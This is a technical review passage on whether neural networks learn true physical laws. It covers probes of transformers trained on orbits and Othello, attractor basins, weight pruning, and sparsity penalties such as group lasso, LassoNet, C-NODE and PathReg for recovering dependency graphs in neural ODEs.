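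They also gave three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without telling them that the quantity was a force. The models had to predict the force at the remaining times, and most of the results were poor. This was a small test of models that are now well out of date, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

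### Replies and later tests

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the released transformer and attribute its failure to the bins. The transformer represents each bin by 768 numbers that are random at the start of training, so it has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together. The weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts a bin's coordinate has an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and in this representation a circular orbit breaks up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't compute distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions.

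That argument is slightly overstated. The forecasts are so accurate that the network must distinguish the bins, and its later layers could reconstruct the distances in a way that a weighted sum misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear map is possible in principle.

One paper proposes three changes to how a transformer is trained to predict planetary orbits: use continuous coordinates, add noise to the past positions during training so that small errors do not build up, and let the network see only the most recent positions. It reports that a transformer given a long history continues the ellipse, as Kepler would, while one given a short history computes forces, as Newton would.

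There is a simple reason why a short history should help. For a small time step $h$,

$$x(t+h) - 2x(t) + x(t-h) \approx h^2 a(t)$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. A network that sees only $x(t)$ and $x(t-h)$ can therefore predict $x(t+h)$ accurately on every orbit only if it has the right acceleration at every state. The test orbits of Liu and colleagues all have the same value of $GM$, however. In the data of Vafa and colleagues the star's mass varies, and a network needs more of the history to work it out.

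Methods that look for an explicit law can find one in orbital data. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) recovered the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids. To test whether one law works for bodies outside the fit, it fitted a relation to 277 of the asteroids and used it to predict the coefficients for the other 31. The median error was eight parts per million, and the resulting radial accelerations were almost as accurate as those from fitting each orbit separately.

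### Why a failed probe does not prove the law is absent

A probe can fail because it tests for information the data did not contain. Gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, and a network could forecast almost perfectly without any information about it. But the mass is one of the six state variables and enters the formula for the force. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues ran another version of the probe whose fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every orbit, enough in principle to work out a constant such as the mass. The scores were still poor, so the missing mass is probably not the main explanation.

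The choice of variables also matters. A network might represent an orbit by its size, elongation and orientation, plus the planet's place along it and direction of travel. For a given star, these contain the same information as position and velocity. But the orbital probe relies on closeness, and two orbits that are close in one description need not be close in the other. Vafa and colleagues mention a similar problem with a more common kind of probe, which is used to read the state from a network's internal activity. On networks trained on the board game Othello, its results depend on whether the researcher describes the pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

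Their Othello results show that a network can score badly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal move 99.9 percent of the time. The probe checks two things: whether different move sequences that lead to the same board get the same output, and whether sequences that lead to different boards get different outputs. Out of a perfect 1, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both learned to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the trained one was right 96 percent of the time and the untrained one 75 percent.

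The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same legal next moves. Training does little to make the network represent the differences between such boards, because those differences don't matter for predicting the next legal move.

Passing a test of this kind would not prove that a model contains the law, either. The oracle that led the program to Newton's law was a lookup table with no formula. For each new state, it found the two most similar states with known forces and used those forces. The test shows only whether a model's predictions follow the law over the sampled states, not how the model produces them.

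### Systems with more than one long-term behaviour

Göring and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a model can reproduce a system's long-term behaviour in one region and get it completely wrong in another. An attractor is a state, cycle or more complicated set that trajectories settle into, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead there. A multistable system, such as the model neuron that can either fire or rest, has more than one attractor.

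For example, in the system $dx/dt = x - x^3$, trajectories that start above zero settle at $x = 1$, and those that start below zero settle at $x = -1$. If all the training trajectories start above zero, a law that equals $x - x^3$ for positive $x$ and $-x$ for negative $x$ fits them exactly. But it wrongly predicts that every trajectory starting below zero settles at 0.

Göring and colleagues also argue that squared forecast error is the wrong way to detect this. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even forecasts from the true law soon have a large squared error. They instead use two measures of long-term behaviour. The first compares how much time the true and predicted trajectories spend in each part of the state space. The second is the share of starting states for which the model gets the type or location of the long-term behaviour wrong.

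They prove that if a model misses an attractor, its error is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. In the example, if the test states are spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, half of them fail. If the missed basin covered only 1 percent of the region, the average error over starting states would be small, even though that basin might be the important one, such as the one that leads to the collapse of a fishery.

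They also prove that networks with no built-in assumptions about the form of the law generally cannot generalise to basins outside the training data, and in their experiments the major types of method failed to do so. Assumptions about the form can help a lot. For example, a learner that allows only cubic polynomials would recover $x - x^3$ from one recording in either basin, and so would reproduce both basins.

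Later work has not removed this limit. Gallo and colleagues report that Shumaylov and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the law can be any continuous function, one trajectory identifies it in a region only if the trajectory visits every part of that region. Trede and colleagues made progress on predicting the effect of changed parameters, but they also relied on restricting the form of the model.

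### Whether a useful model needs the true law

Some researchers think these tests are too strict. Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, points out that people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, probably by extending a familiar curve. If the only task is to predict planetary orbits, continuing an ellipse is as accurate as computing forces, and Liu sees no reason to say a network that does this has failed to model the world.

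Testing on held-out data is largely adequate for forecasting an undisturbed system, as long as new cases resemble the training data. An observatory deciding where to point its telescope next month needs only the planet's position, so a held-out test on similar orbits is the right check.

The difference between continuing an ellipse and applying Newton's law matters when the task changes. Liu's example is chaotic motion, such as that of three bodies of similar mass, which does not follow ellipses. Newton's equations still apply there without new fitting. Ellipses also could not explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, but astronomers used Newton's law to calculate where an unseen planet must be and found Neptune there.

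Some evidence suggests that scoring well on the probe has practical value, though it comes from too few networks to be conclusive. Vafa and colleagues compared five types of network on three new tasks about the Othello board. Those with better probe scores tended to do better on the tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

Testing is hardest on a system whose law nobody knows, which is where scientists would most like to use these models. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* suggests testing a model first where the truth is known, and trusting it more elsewhere if it does well. This is sensible, but success on one system is only limited evidence of success on another. A method that recovers gravity from planets at many different distances could still return the spring law for a planet on a circular orbit, because data from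 a circular orbit fit both laws.

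## Weight sparsity: what removing weights does and does not do

A trained network usually has many more weights than it needs. Setting most of them to zero makes the network simpler and has other benefits, including better predictions on new data of the same kind. But this alone rarely stops the network from depending on the wrong variables, so the simpler network may be no closer to the true law.

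### Pruning by magnitude

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. It usually alternates with training:

1. Train the full network.
2. Set the smallest fraction $p$ of the remaining weights to zero and hold them there.
3. Train the remaining weights again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough, or until the error on held-out data starts to rise.

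After $n$ rounds a fraction $(1-p)^n$ of the weights is left. With $p = 0.3$, 13 rounds leave about 1 percent.

Researchers can also penalize the sum of the absolute values of the weights during training, which is called an L1 penalty. Lundby, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) note in *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics* that this usually makes weights very small but not exactly zero, so they still need pruning. The penalty also shrinks weights that the network needs. For example, the error $(w-2)^2$ is smallest at $w = 2$, but adding a penalty of $|w|$ moves the minimum to $w = 1.5$.

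### L0 gates

An L0 penalty counts the non-zero weights, so it penalizes a weight of 5 as much as a weight of 0.05. In the example above, keeping $w = 2$ adds a penalty of 1, while setting $w$ to zero adds an error of 4, so the weight stays at exactly 2. A count does not change smoothly, so gradient-based training cannot use it directly. Trying every combination of zero and non-zero weights is also infeasible, since even 120 weights have $2^{120}$ combinations.

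Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, get around this by multiplying each weight by a random gate:

$$w_j = \tilde{w}_j z_j, \qquad z_j = \min(1, \max(0, s_j))$$

Here $\tilde{w}_j$ is the ordinary adjustable weight and $s_j$ is a random number that the program redraws during training. The second formula is called a hard sigmoid. It turns any negative $s_j$ into exactly 0 and any $s_j$ above 1 into exactly 1, and leaves the values in between alone. The gate is open (non-zero) when $s_j$ is positive, so the training program minimises

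$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\tilde{w} \odot z)\right] + \lambda \sum_j P(s_j > 0)$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $\tilde{w} \odot z$ is the list of gated weights, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random gates and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the expected number of open gates. Each probability changes smoothly with the settings of its gate's distribution, so the program can adjust those settings along with the weights.

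Louizos and colleagues draw $s_j$ from a distribution with an adjustable location, $\log \alpha_j$. They start with a random variable between 0 and 1 and stretch its range slightly, for example to run from $-0.1$ to $1.1$, so that some of the probability falls below 0 and some above 1. With that range and a second setting, the temperature $\beta$, at 0.5, the gate is open with probability

$$P(s_j > 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\log \alpha_j + 1.2)}}$$

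This is 0.77 at $\log \alpha_j = 0$ and 0.14 at $\log \alpha_j = -3$. After training, a fixed value replaces the random gate. That value is exactly zero when $\log \alpha_j$ is below about $-2.4$.

Roughly, a gate stays open if closing it would raise the prediction error by more than it would lower the penalty. This criterion does not test whether the weight connects variables that are connected in the true law.

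### What sparse weights are good for

People usually remove weights to save memory, speed up computation and reduce overfitting. The speedup is often less than proportional to the number of weights removed, because standard matrix multiplication still processes the zeros. Lundby and colleagues removed 93 percent of the weights in a small network, but the number of multiplications fell by only about 70 percent, because that reduction depends on removing whole units.

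The main early evidence that pruning helps neural ODEs generalise comes from *Sparse Flows*, in which Liebenwein, Hasani and colleagues (2021) pruned continuous normalizing flows. These are neural ODEs that generate data by moving random points along a learned vector field until they are distributed like the training data. The loss measures how improbable the model makes held-out data, so lower is better. The table gives some of the results for measurements from a particle physics experiment (MINIBOONE) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), whose losses are in different units.

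| Data | Parameters | Loss on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| MINIBOONE | 821,000 (unpruned) | 10.50 |
| | 186,000 | 10.81 |
| | 32,000 | 9.95 |
| | 18,000 | 10.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,360,000 (unpruned) | 3.44 |
| | 657,000 | 3.36 |
| | 186,000 | 3.42 |

On MINIBOONE the best pruned network had 4 percent of the original parameters, and one with 2 percent did about as well as the full network. Moderate pruning, however, made the loss slightly worse. On the other four tabular datasets, every pruned network beat the unpruned one.

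Liebenwein and colleagues also found that unpruned flows tended to put points in the gaps between clusters of data. On one synthetic dataset, the share of generated points close to a cluster rose from 73 percent to 84 percent when they removed about half the network, and fell to 36 percent when they removed 98 percent. They suggest that moderate pruning helps because it leads training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less.

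None of these experiments tested whether the network had learned a true law, because the data are unordered points with no underlying dynamical law. Any vector field that moves the random cloud into the right distribution is equally good. For example, if the starting cloud and the target are the same round cloud, a field that is zero everywhere and a field that rotates the points about the centre both give a perfect loss. Aliee and colleagues point out that the study also did not assess forecasts of future values. Its evidence is about overfitting, which the earlier examples show is a separate problem from learning the wrong law.

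### Why the dependencies survive

An output of a network can depend on an input only if at least one path of non-zero weights connects them. Take a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and keep each weight at random with probability $d$. The path through a given hidden unit needs two weights, so it survives with probability $d^2$. The input and output lose contact only if all 100 paths break, so they stay connected with probability

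$$1 - (1 - d^2)^{100}$$

| Weights removed | Average number of surviving paths | Probability that an input still reaches an output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | more than 0.999 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A network with 80 percent of its weights removed at random therefore still has almost every possible arrow in its dependency graph. Extra layers make this worse because they add paths. With two hidden layers of 100 units, an input is still connected to a given output with probability above 0.99 when 90 percent of the weights are removed at random.

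Pruning enough weights at random does remove connections, but it is as likely to remove a true connection as a false one. In the drug example, if we treat the arrows as independent, the chance of keeping exactly the four true arrows is about 1 in 500 even at the best pruning level.

Pruning can also leave weights that no longer lie on any path from an input to an output. In *Connectivity Matters*, Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) found few such weights in moderately pruned image classifiers. When they removed 99 percent of the weights at random from a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, about nine in ten of the surviving weights were of this kind.

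An output may not depend on an input even if a path still connects them, since the contributions of two paths can cancel. Exact cancellation is unlikely after ordinary training, though. Aliee and colleagues found that L0 gates could remove half of a network's weights without disconnecting any input from any output.

### Removing dependencies removes weights

The reverse relation is stronger, since a network with few dependencies must have many zero weights unless paths cancel. In the drug example, each hidden unit has six possible weights, three from the inputs and three to the outputs. A unit that takes input only from the gut can feed only the gut and blood equations, so it has at most three nonzero weights. The same limit applies to a unit that takes input only from the blood, which can feed only the blood and urine equations, and to a unit that takes input from both, which can feed only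 the blood equation. So at least half the weights must be zero, however many hidden units there are.

Giving a group of weights a single shared gate is one way to control which weights become zero. Louizos and colleagues do this for all the weights that leave a unit, mainly to save computation. When the unit is an input variable, closing the gate removes that variable from every equation. In the drug example, this could remove urine as an input, since it affects nothing, but the false arrows from gut to urine and from blood to gut could remain. PathReg, a method by Aliee and colleagues, instead uses the gates to penalise whole paths from an input to an output.

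### When pruning finds the right inputs

Pruning in practice can find meaningful structure, unlike random pruning. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, applied magnitude pruning to a network that classified 1.3 million small images and had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours. After pruning removed 99 percent of the weights, the most connected units in the first layer took input from small patches of neighbouring pixels, and accuracy rose from under 9 percent to over 12 percent. But when they used only a small fraction of the images, or grouped the image categories arbitrarily, the surviving connections looked like those left by random pruning.

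Magnitude pruning isolates the right inputs only if it breaks every path from a wrong input before it breaks the paths needed to compute the law.

The inputs must be on comparable scales. If we record an amount in grams instead of milligrams, the numbers become 1,000 times smaller, and the network needs weights on that input 1,000 times larger to compute the same function. Researchers usually rescale the variables to avoid this.

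Pruning must also stop at the right level, which is hard to choose when nobody knows how many inputs the law uses. Pruning may remove a true input with a small effect before it removes a false one. Similarly, *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* (2025) reports that it is hard to recover the signal with penalties alone, especially when the redundant inputs have small but non-zero effects.

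Most importantly, the data must distinguish the inputs. Suppose we fit $dx/dt = ax + by$ by gradient descent to the earlier example of two quantities that decay together. Because $x$ and $y$ are always equal, every training step changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. Training stops when $a + b = -1$, for example at $a = -0.3$ and $b = -0.7$. Pruning then removes the smaller weight, $a$, and retraining gives $dx/dt = -y$, which fits the data perfectly but has the wrong input. With random starting weights, pruning keeps the correct input in a given equation half the time, and in both equations only a quarter of the time.

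*Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (Vural and Erdogdu, 2024) proves that a form of pruning can work when such problems are absent. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, only a few of them matter, there are enough samples, and the pruning level matches the true sparsity. The method ranks inputs by the size of the error gradient before training and removes whole inputs.

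Even under these assumptions, a simple ranking can fail. In one of their examples, the output depends on two inputs through their squares and a linear term. The gradient has size 0.28 for the two relevant inputs and 0.40 for every irrelevant one, so the ranking would discard the relevant inputs. They fix this by ranking the even and odd parts of the network's response separately.

A network can also be designed so that removing weights removes whole variables or terms. *SHRIMP* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2021) lets each hidden unit take input from only a few variables, then prunes whole units by magnitude. Removing all the units that use a variable removes the variable, and the method recovered the correct inputs of a simple additive function. *Robust Moment Identification for Nonlinear PDEs via a Neural ODE Approach* (2025) goes further by using a neural ODE whose weights are the coefficients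 of a written equation, so deleting a weight deletes a term.

Ordinary networks do not have this property, and Lundby and colleagues show that sparse training can leave them with the wrong inputs. They simulated an aluminium production cell with known equations, varied the controls at random to make the data more informative, and trained 100 sparse networks from different random starting weights. The rate at which the mass of the frozen layer on the cell's side wall changes depends on six variables. All 100 networks used the wall temperature and the feed rate of alumina, the raw material, to predict this rate, although neither enters its equation. Only 22 used the temperature of the frozen layer, which does enter it.

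Lundby and colleagues suggest that the networks used the wall temperature as a substitute because the two temperatures are strongly correlated. The networks may have used the feed rate because the simulation recorded the cell every 30 seconds, which is long enough for new material to change the chemistry and for the chemistry to change the frozen layer. In another equation, all 100 networks left out the electric current, a true input with a very small effect.

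The pruned networks agreed closely with each other, so agreement between training runs is not evidence that they have found the right inputs. They also forecast better over long periods than the unpruned networks, some of which diverged.

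## Training a network to use few inputs

Deleting individual weights gives little control over which variables an equation uses. Several methods instead add a term to the training loss that directly penalizes an equation's dependence on its input variables.

The ideal penalty would be the number of arrows in the network's dependency graph:

$$C(f) = \#\{(i,j) : f_i \text{ is not constant in } x_j\}$$

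Aliee and colleagues aim to minimise this count in *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs*. Like the number of non-zero weights, the count changes only in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. Ignoring dependencies weaker than some threshold does not help, because the count still jumps when a dependency crosses the threshold. C-NODE, the group lasso, LassoNet and PathReg therefore each use a different, smoother substitute.

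### C-NODE: the strength of each connection

C-NODE (causal neural ODE) is the method that Aliee and colleagues propose in the same paper. It uses one network for the whole system. If the network has weight matrices $W^1, \dots, W^{L+1}$, from the first layer to the last, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \left( |W^{L+1}| \cdots |W^1| \right)_{ij}$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To get entry $(i,j)$ of the product, multiply the absolute weights along each path from input $j$ to output $i$, then add up the paths. If the entry is zero, no path connects the two, so the output cannot depend on the input.

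The reverse does not hold. Take a network with one input $y$, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use the common function $r(s) = \max(0, s)$, known as ReLU. Here are two choices of weights:

| Output | Simplifies to | Depends on $y$? | Product of absolute weights | Product with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r(y) - r(y)$ | $0$ | no | 2 | 0 |
| $r(y) + r(-y)$ | $\lvert y \rvert$ | yes | 2 | 0 |

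In the first network, the two contributions cancel at every value of $y$, but the product of absolute weights is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 2$. The measure therefore overstates the dependence. Because it is an upper bound, using it can add false arrows but cannot omit true ones.

The 2021 version of the paper used the signed product even for nonlinear networks, and Aliee and colleagues argued that a zero in it always rules out a dependence. The second network is a counterexample, and the 2025 revision uses absolute values instead. The signed product is correct for linear networks, where it is the learned coefficient matrix.

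C-NODE adds little computation, since it needs only one network and a few extra matrix multiplications per training step. However, it penalises the strength of connections rather than their number, so one connection of strength 2 is penalised as much as twenty of strength 0.1. Like an L1 penalty on single weights, it also shrinks the true connections and seldom makes any connection exactly zero, so someone must choose a threshold below which a connection counts as absent. Aliee and colleagues used 0.05 for linear systems in the 2021 version and 0.00001 in their later comparison of methods.

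### Group lasso: a separate network for each equation

Bellot, Branson and van der Schaar (2021), in *Neural graphical modelling in continuous-time*, train a separate network for each variable's rate of change. In the network for output $i$, let $a_{ij}$ be the list of first-layer weights that leave input $j$. The group lasso penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{i,j} \lVert a_{ij} \rVert, \qquad \lVert a \rVert = \sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \cdots}$$

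If every weight in $a_{ij}$ is zero, variable $j$ cannot enter equation $i$, whatever the later layers do.

The penalty produces exact zeros because the training program handles it separately from the forecast error. After each ordinary gradient step, it replaces every list $a$ by

$$a \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert a \rVert}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is $\lambda$ times the step size. With $\tau = 0.1$, the list $(0.03, 0.04)$ has length 0.05 and becomes exactly zero, while the list $(3, 4)$ has length 5 and shrinks only to 4.9.

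A list can also be non-zero when the output does not depend on the input $x_j$, as in the cancelling example. In that case, we can replace $x_j$ with zero without changing the output, which is the same as setting $a_{ij}$ to zero. So every network has an equivalent one whose first layer shows the correct arrows.

The plain group lasso takes the same amount off every list, so a penalty strong enough to remove the false inputs also distorts the true ones. Bellot and colleagues therefore run it twice, the second time with each list's penalty divided by a power of its length after the first run. If two lists have lengths 5 and 0.1 and the power is 1, the second run penalises the weaker one 50 times as heavily. They prove that this method, the adaptive group lasso, recovers the correct graph with probability approaching 1 as the number of samples and the length of the recording both grow. They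 say the plain version generally does not.

The proof applies to systems with continual random disturbances, requires recordings of every variable, and assumes that every network with the lowest possible error computes the same function as the true law. The two quantities that decay together violate this last assumption, because infinitely many laws have zero error on an undisturbed recording. With a finite recording, the true dependencies must also be strong enough, and nobody can check this from the data.

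The main drawback is that each variable needs its own network. With 93 variables and 50 units in each first layer, the first layers alone have $93 \times 93 \times 50 \approx 432{,}000$ weights, compared with 4,650 for a single shared network. Aliee and colleagues could not get the method to work on motion-capture data with 93 variables. The method also works poorly when variables have very different scales. In a simulation of how yeast breaks down sugar, 44 percent of the arrows that Bellot and colleagues' method produced were false.

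Penalising only the first layer's weights can lower the penalty without making the network use fewer inputs. In a ReLU network, making the first layer's weights and biases ten times smaller and the next layer's weights ten times larger leaves the output unchanged but cuts the penalty to a tenth. Bellot and colleagues assume bounds on the weights, which limit this rescaling. C-NODE avoids the problem by penalising the product of the weights along each path, which the rescaling does not change.

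### LassoNet: a linear connection that limits each input

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, designed their method for networks with one output. The model is a linear part plus an ordinary network $g$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \theta_j x_j + g(x)$$

Training minimises the error plus $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, with no first-layer weight from input $j$ allowed to exceed $M|\theta_j|$ in size. With $M = 10$, the default, an input with $\theta_j = 0.02$ can have first-layer weights of at most 0.2 in size. If $\theta_j$ is zero, all of these weights must be zero and the model does not use the input.

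Setting $M = 0$ leaves only the linear part, which is the standard lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute values of its coefficients. A very large $M$ gives an ordinary network with no limit on its inputs. For values in between, an input with a purely nonlinear effect, such as $x_j^2$, still needs a non-zero $\theta_j$, and the network then has to cancel the unneeded linear term.

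Like the group lasso, LassoNet produces exact zeros through a separate step after each gradient step. It trains the full network once, then raises $\lambda$ a little at a time, starting each fit from the previous one. This yields a series of models, from all inputs to none, with about as much computation as training one. Lemhadri and colleagues found that starting from the full network gave better predictions than starting from a sparse one, which tended to get stuck in poor solutions. In one test, they added 13 columns of random noise to a housing dataset with 13 real variables. The best model used 13 inputs, 12 of them real. Because the penalty shrinks the remaining weights, they suggest retraining on the selected inputs.

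Trouble arises when LassoNet has to learn a system of equations. In Aliee and colleagues' extension to neural ODEs, every input has a linear connection to every output, and the limit on its first-layer weights depends on the size of all those connections together:

$$\max_h |W^1_{hj}| \le M \sqrt{\sum_i S_{ij}^2}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the linear connection from input $j$ to output $i$, and $W^1_{hj}$ is the weight from input $j$ to hidden unit $h$. If variable $j$ matters to even one equation, LassoNet lets it into the hidden layer, through which it can affect every other equation. Like a single gate per input, LassoNet can therefore remove a variable from all the equations at once, but not from just one. In a system where every variable affects its own rate of change, it could not remove any input without harming the fit. This may be why LassoNet left every input connected to every output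 in Aliee and colleagues' first test. Training a separate LassoNet for each equation would avoid the problem, but would take about as much computation as the group lasso.

### PathReg: the number of open paths

PathReg, which Aliee and colleagues introduced in *Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, gives every weight a random gate of the kind that Louizos and colleagues use. A path from an input to an output is open if all the gates along it are open. If the gates on a two-step path are open with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the path is open with probability 0.45. The penalty adds up these probabilities over all paths, which gives the expected number of open paths:

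$$\lambda_0 \sum_{i,j} \left( G^{L+1} \cdots G^1 \right)_{ij}$$

Each entry of $G^l$ is the probability that the corresponding gate in layer $l$ is open. The penalty has the same form as C-NODE's, with these probabilities in place of absolute weights.

The table compares three possible networks for the drug example, each with one hidden layer. The first two are the 6-weight and 47-weight networks described earlier. The third uses a single hidden unit for each equation.

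| Network | Arrows | Non-zero weights | Open paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit connected to everything | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 units, correct arrows only | 4 | 47 | 27 |
| 3 units, correct arrows only | 4 | 7 | 4 |

A penalty on the number of weights favours the first network, which has every possible arrow. That network could not fit the drug data, because its three outputs are all multiples of the same unit's activity. PathReg penalises the number of paths instead, which favours the third network, the one with only the correct arrows. But the number of paths is only an upper bound on the number of arrows. The second network also has only the correct arrows, yet PathReg penalises it three times as heavily as the first. PathReg therefore discourages having many hidden units, which a complicated law may need.

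PathReg gives exact zeros from a single network, without a threshold. On its own, it does not shrink the weights whose gates stay open, but Aliee and colleagues add C-NODE's penalty, which does shrink them. PathReg also requires an extra adjustable number for every weight and a second penalty strength to choose, and its random gates make training noisier.

### A separate number for each arrow

Several recent methods attach an adjustable number directly to each possible arrow. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*, write the law as

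$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = u\Big(x_i,\ \sum_j w_{ji}\, m(x_i, x_j)\Big)$$

All the variables share the neural networks $u$ and $m$, and the penalty is $\lambda \sum |w_{ji}|$. If a weight $w_{ji}$ falls below zero, the program resets it to zero, and variable $j$ no longer influences variable $i$. A system of 100 variables needs 10,000 arrow weights and two networks, whereas the group lasso needs 100 networks. On simulated systems of that size, the method ranked true arrows above false ones almost perfectly, while Bellot and colleagues' method did well on only one of the four types of system.

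Sharing the functions assumes that every pair of variables interacts by the same rule, up to a positive factor. This strong assumption about the law probably accounts for much of this advantage. It also means that two genes at the same level of activity could never push a third in opposite directions, although some genes activate their targets and others repress them.

A gate on each input can replace the weight. *GRACE* (2026), a method for data recorded at regular time steps, puts a random gate on each candidate input of each output and penalises the expected number of open gates. Penalising the network's partial derivatives is an alternative, but it adds a lot of computation to every training step. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) presents input gates as a substitute that needs less computation, since a closed gate makes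 the corresponding derivative zero at every state.

Trede and colleagues apply the idea to system parameters that can vary. They argue that a parameter usually acts on one specific mechanism. In the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable model of convection, the parameter $\rho$ appears only in the term $\rho x$ of the second equation, so only one of the law's nine partial derivatives changes with $\rho$. An unrestricted network could make the other eight change too, and the errors would grow as $\rho$ moved beyond its training range. They limit these unwanted changes with an absolute-value penalty and a constraint on the rank of the matrix that describes the parameter's influence.

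### Sparsifying a model that experts have already drawn

Hybrid neural ODEs start from a dependency graph drawn by experts and use neural networks for the functions. *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs* applies them to blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The standard physiological model has more than 20 hidden states, such as amounts of insulin in different parts of the body, but researchers can measure fewer than five of its variables. With data from only 105 patients, a network with the full graph overfits.

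The method simplifies the graph in three steps:

1. It merges variables that influence each other in a loop into one combined variable.
2. It adds shortcuts that skip some intermediate variables.
3. It gives every remaining arrow a weight $w$ and trains with the penalty

$$\lambda_1 \sum |w| + \lambda_2 \lVert \Theta \rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ contains the weights of the neural networks.

The second term closes the loophole of shrinking one layer and enlarging the next. Suppose an arrow has weight $w$ and its first-layer weights form a list $\Theta_e$. The output depends only on the product $\Gamma = w\Theta_e$, so training can choose the cheapest way to split $\Gamma$ into its two factors. The cheapest split costs

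$$3 \cdot 2^{-2/3}\, \lambda_1^{2/3} \lambda_2^{1/3}\, \lVert \Gamma \rVert^{2/3}$$

This is a group lasso with an exponent of 2/3 instead of 1. Ignoring the constant, the penalty on a list of length 1 is 1 under both, but the penalty on a list of length 0.001 is 0.01 instead of 0.001. Weak arrows are therefore more likely to disappear, and strong ones shrink less.

The researchers say the method is not meant to recover the true causal graph. Neural networks are so flexible that models with different graphs can make the same predictions, and the researchers consider recovery implausible without strong assumptions about the true system. The first two steps also deliberately remove feedback loops that the body has and add shortcuts that it lacks. The researchers choose the penalty strengths by forecast accuracy on held-out data, and the strengths that forecast best may not be the best for finding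 the correct arrows.

They treat the result as a source of hypotheses. The trained model dropped the feedback through glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. This suggested to them that these patients' weak glucagon response to low glucose may persist when exercise causes the drop. Only a clinical study could confirm this.

### Reading the graph from partial derivatives

A network with no arrow weights needs another way to reveal its dependencies. For nonlinear networks, Aliee and colleagues compute the partial derivative of each output with respect to each input at the recorded times $t_1, \dots, t_N$. They draw an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if

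$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\big(x(t_k)\big) \right| > \epsilon$$

This reading handles cancellation correctly, since $r(y) - r(y)$ has zero derivative and $|y|$ has a nonzero one. The reading still needs a threshold $\epsilon$, which is easier to exceed with a longer recording because the formula sums over the recorded times.

Aliee and colleagues checked these derivatives against the true ones for the predator–prey system. They state that the derivative of the first population's rate of change with respect to the second population is proportional to the second population, and they report that the learned derivative has the same shape as the second population's curve. But the second population enters that rate through a product of the two populations, so the true derivative is proportional to the first. Unless the labels in their plot are swapped, the match is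 evidence against the learned law.

A more basic problem is that the formula only uses states the system visited. Suppose the true law is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \max(0,\ y - 2), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y$$

and the recording starts at $(1, 1)$. Then $y$ never exceeds 1, so the derivative of $x$'s rate with respect to $y$ is zero at every recorded time. The reading would miss the arrow from $y$ to $x$ even if the network contained exactly the true law. But if somebody held $y$ at 5, $x$ would settle at 3 instead of decaying to zero.

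Derivatives can be wrong on the path too. Differentiating $dx/dt = f(x)$ with respect to time gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = J(x)\, f(x)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of all the partial derivatives of $f$. The training method in *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) uses this identity to fit derivatives to recorded accelerations. In a system of three variables, however, $J$ has nine entries, and the acceleration at any moment gives only three equations for them. A trajectory shows how the rates change in the direction in which the system is moving, but not in the other directions. In the example of the two decaying quantities, the identity adds no new constraint on the coefficients.

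*Watch your neighbors* (2026), a study of chaotic systems, also cautions that accurate trajectories do not guarantee accurate derivatives. It trains its model on how the distances between neighbouring states change, which helps because a state's neighbours usually lie in several directions from it.

### Whether each variable has few direct causes

These methods assume that each variable in nature depends directly on only a few others. Aliee and colleagues adopt this assumption explicitly and note that it is common in research on causality. It has independent support in some fields. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes, but only about 1,600 code for transcription factors, the proteins that regulate other genes, and no single one regulates every gene. If only those 1,600 genes can have arrows to other genes, at least 92 percent of the possible arrows between genes are absent. The assumption fails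 for gravity in a solar system, where every planet pulls on every other, so the true dependency graph is dense.

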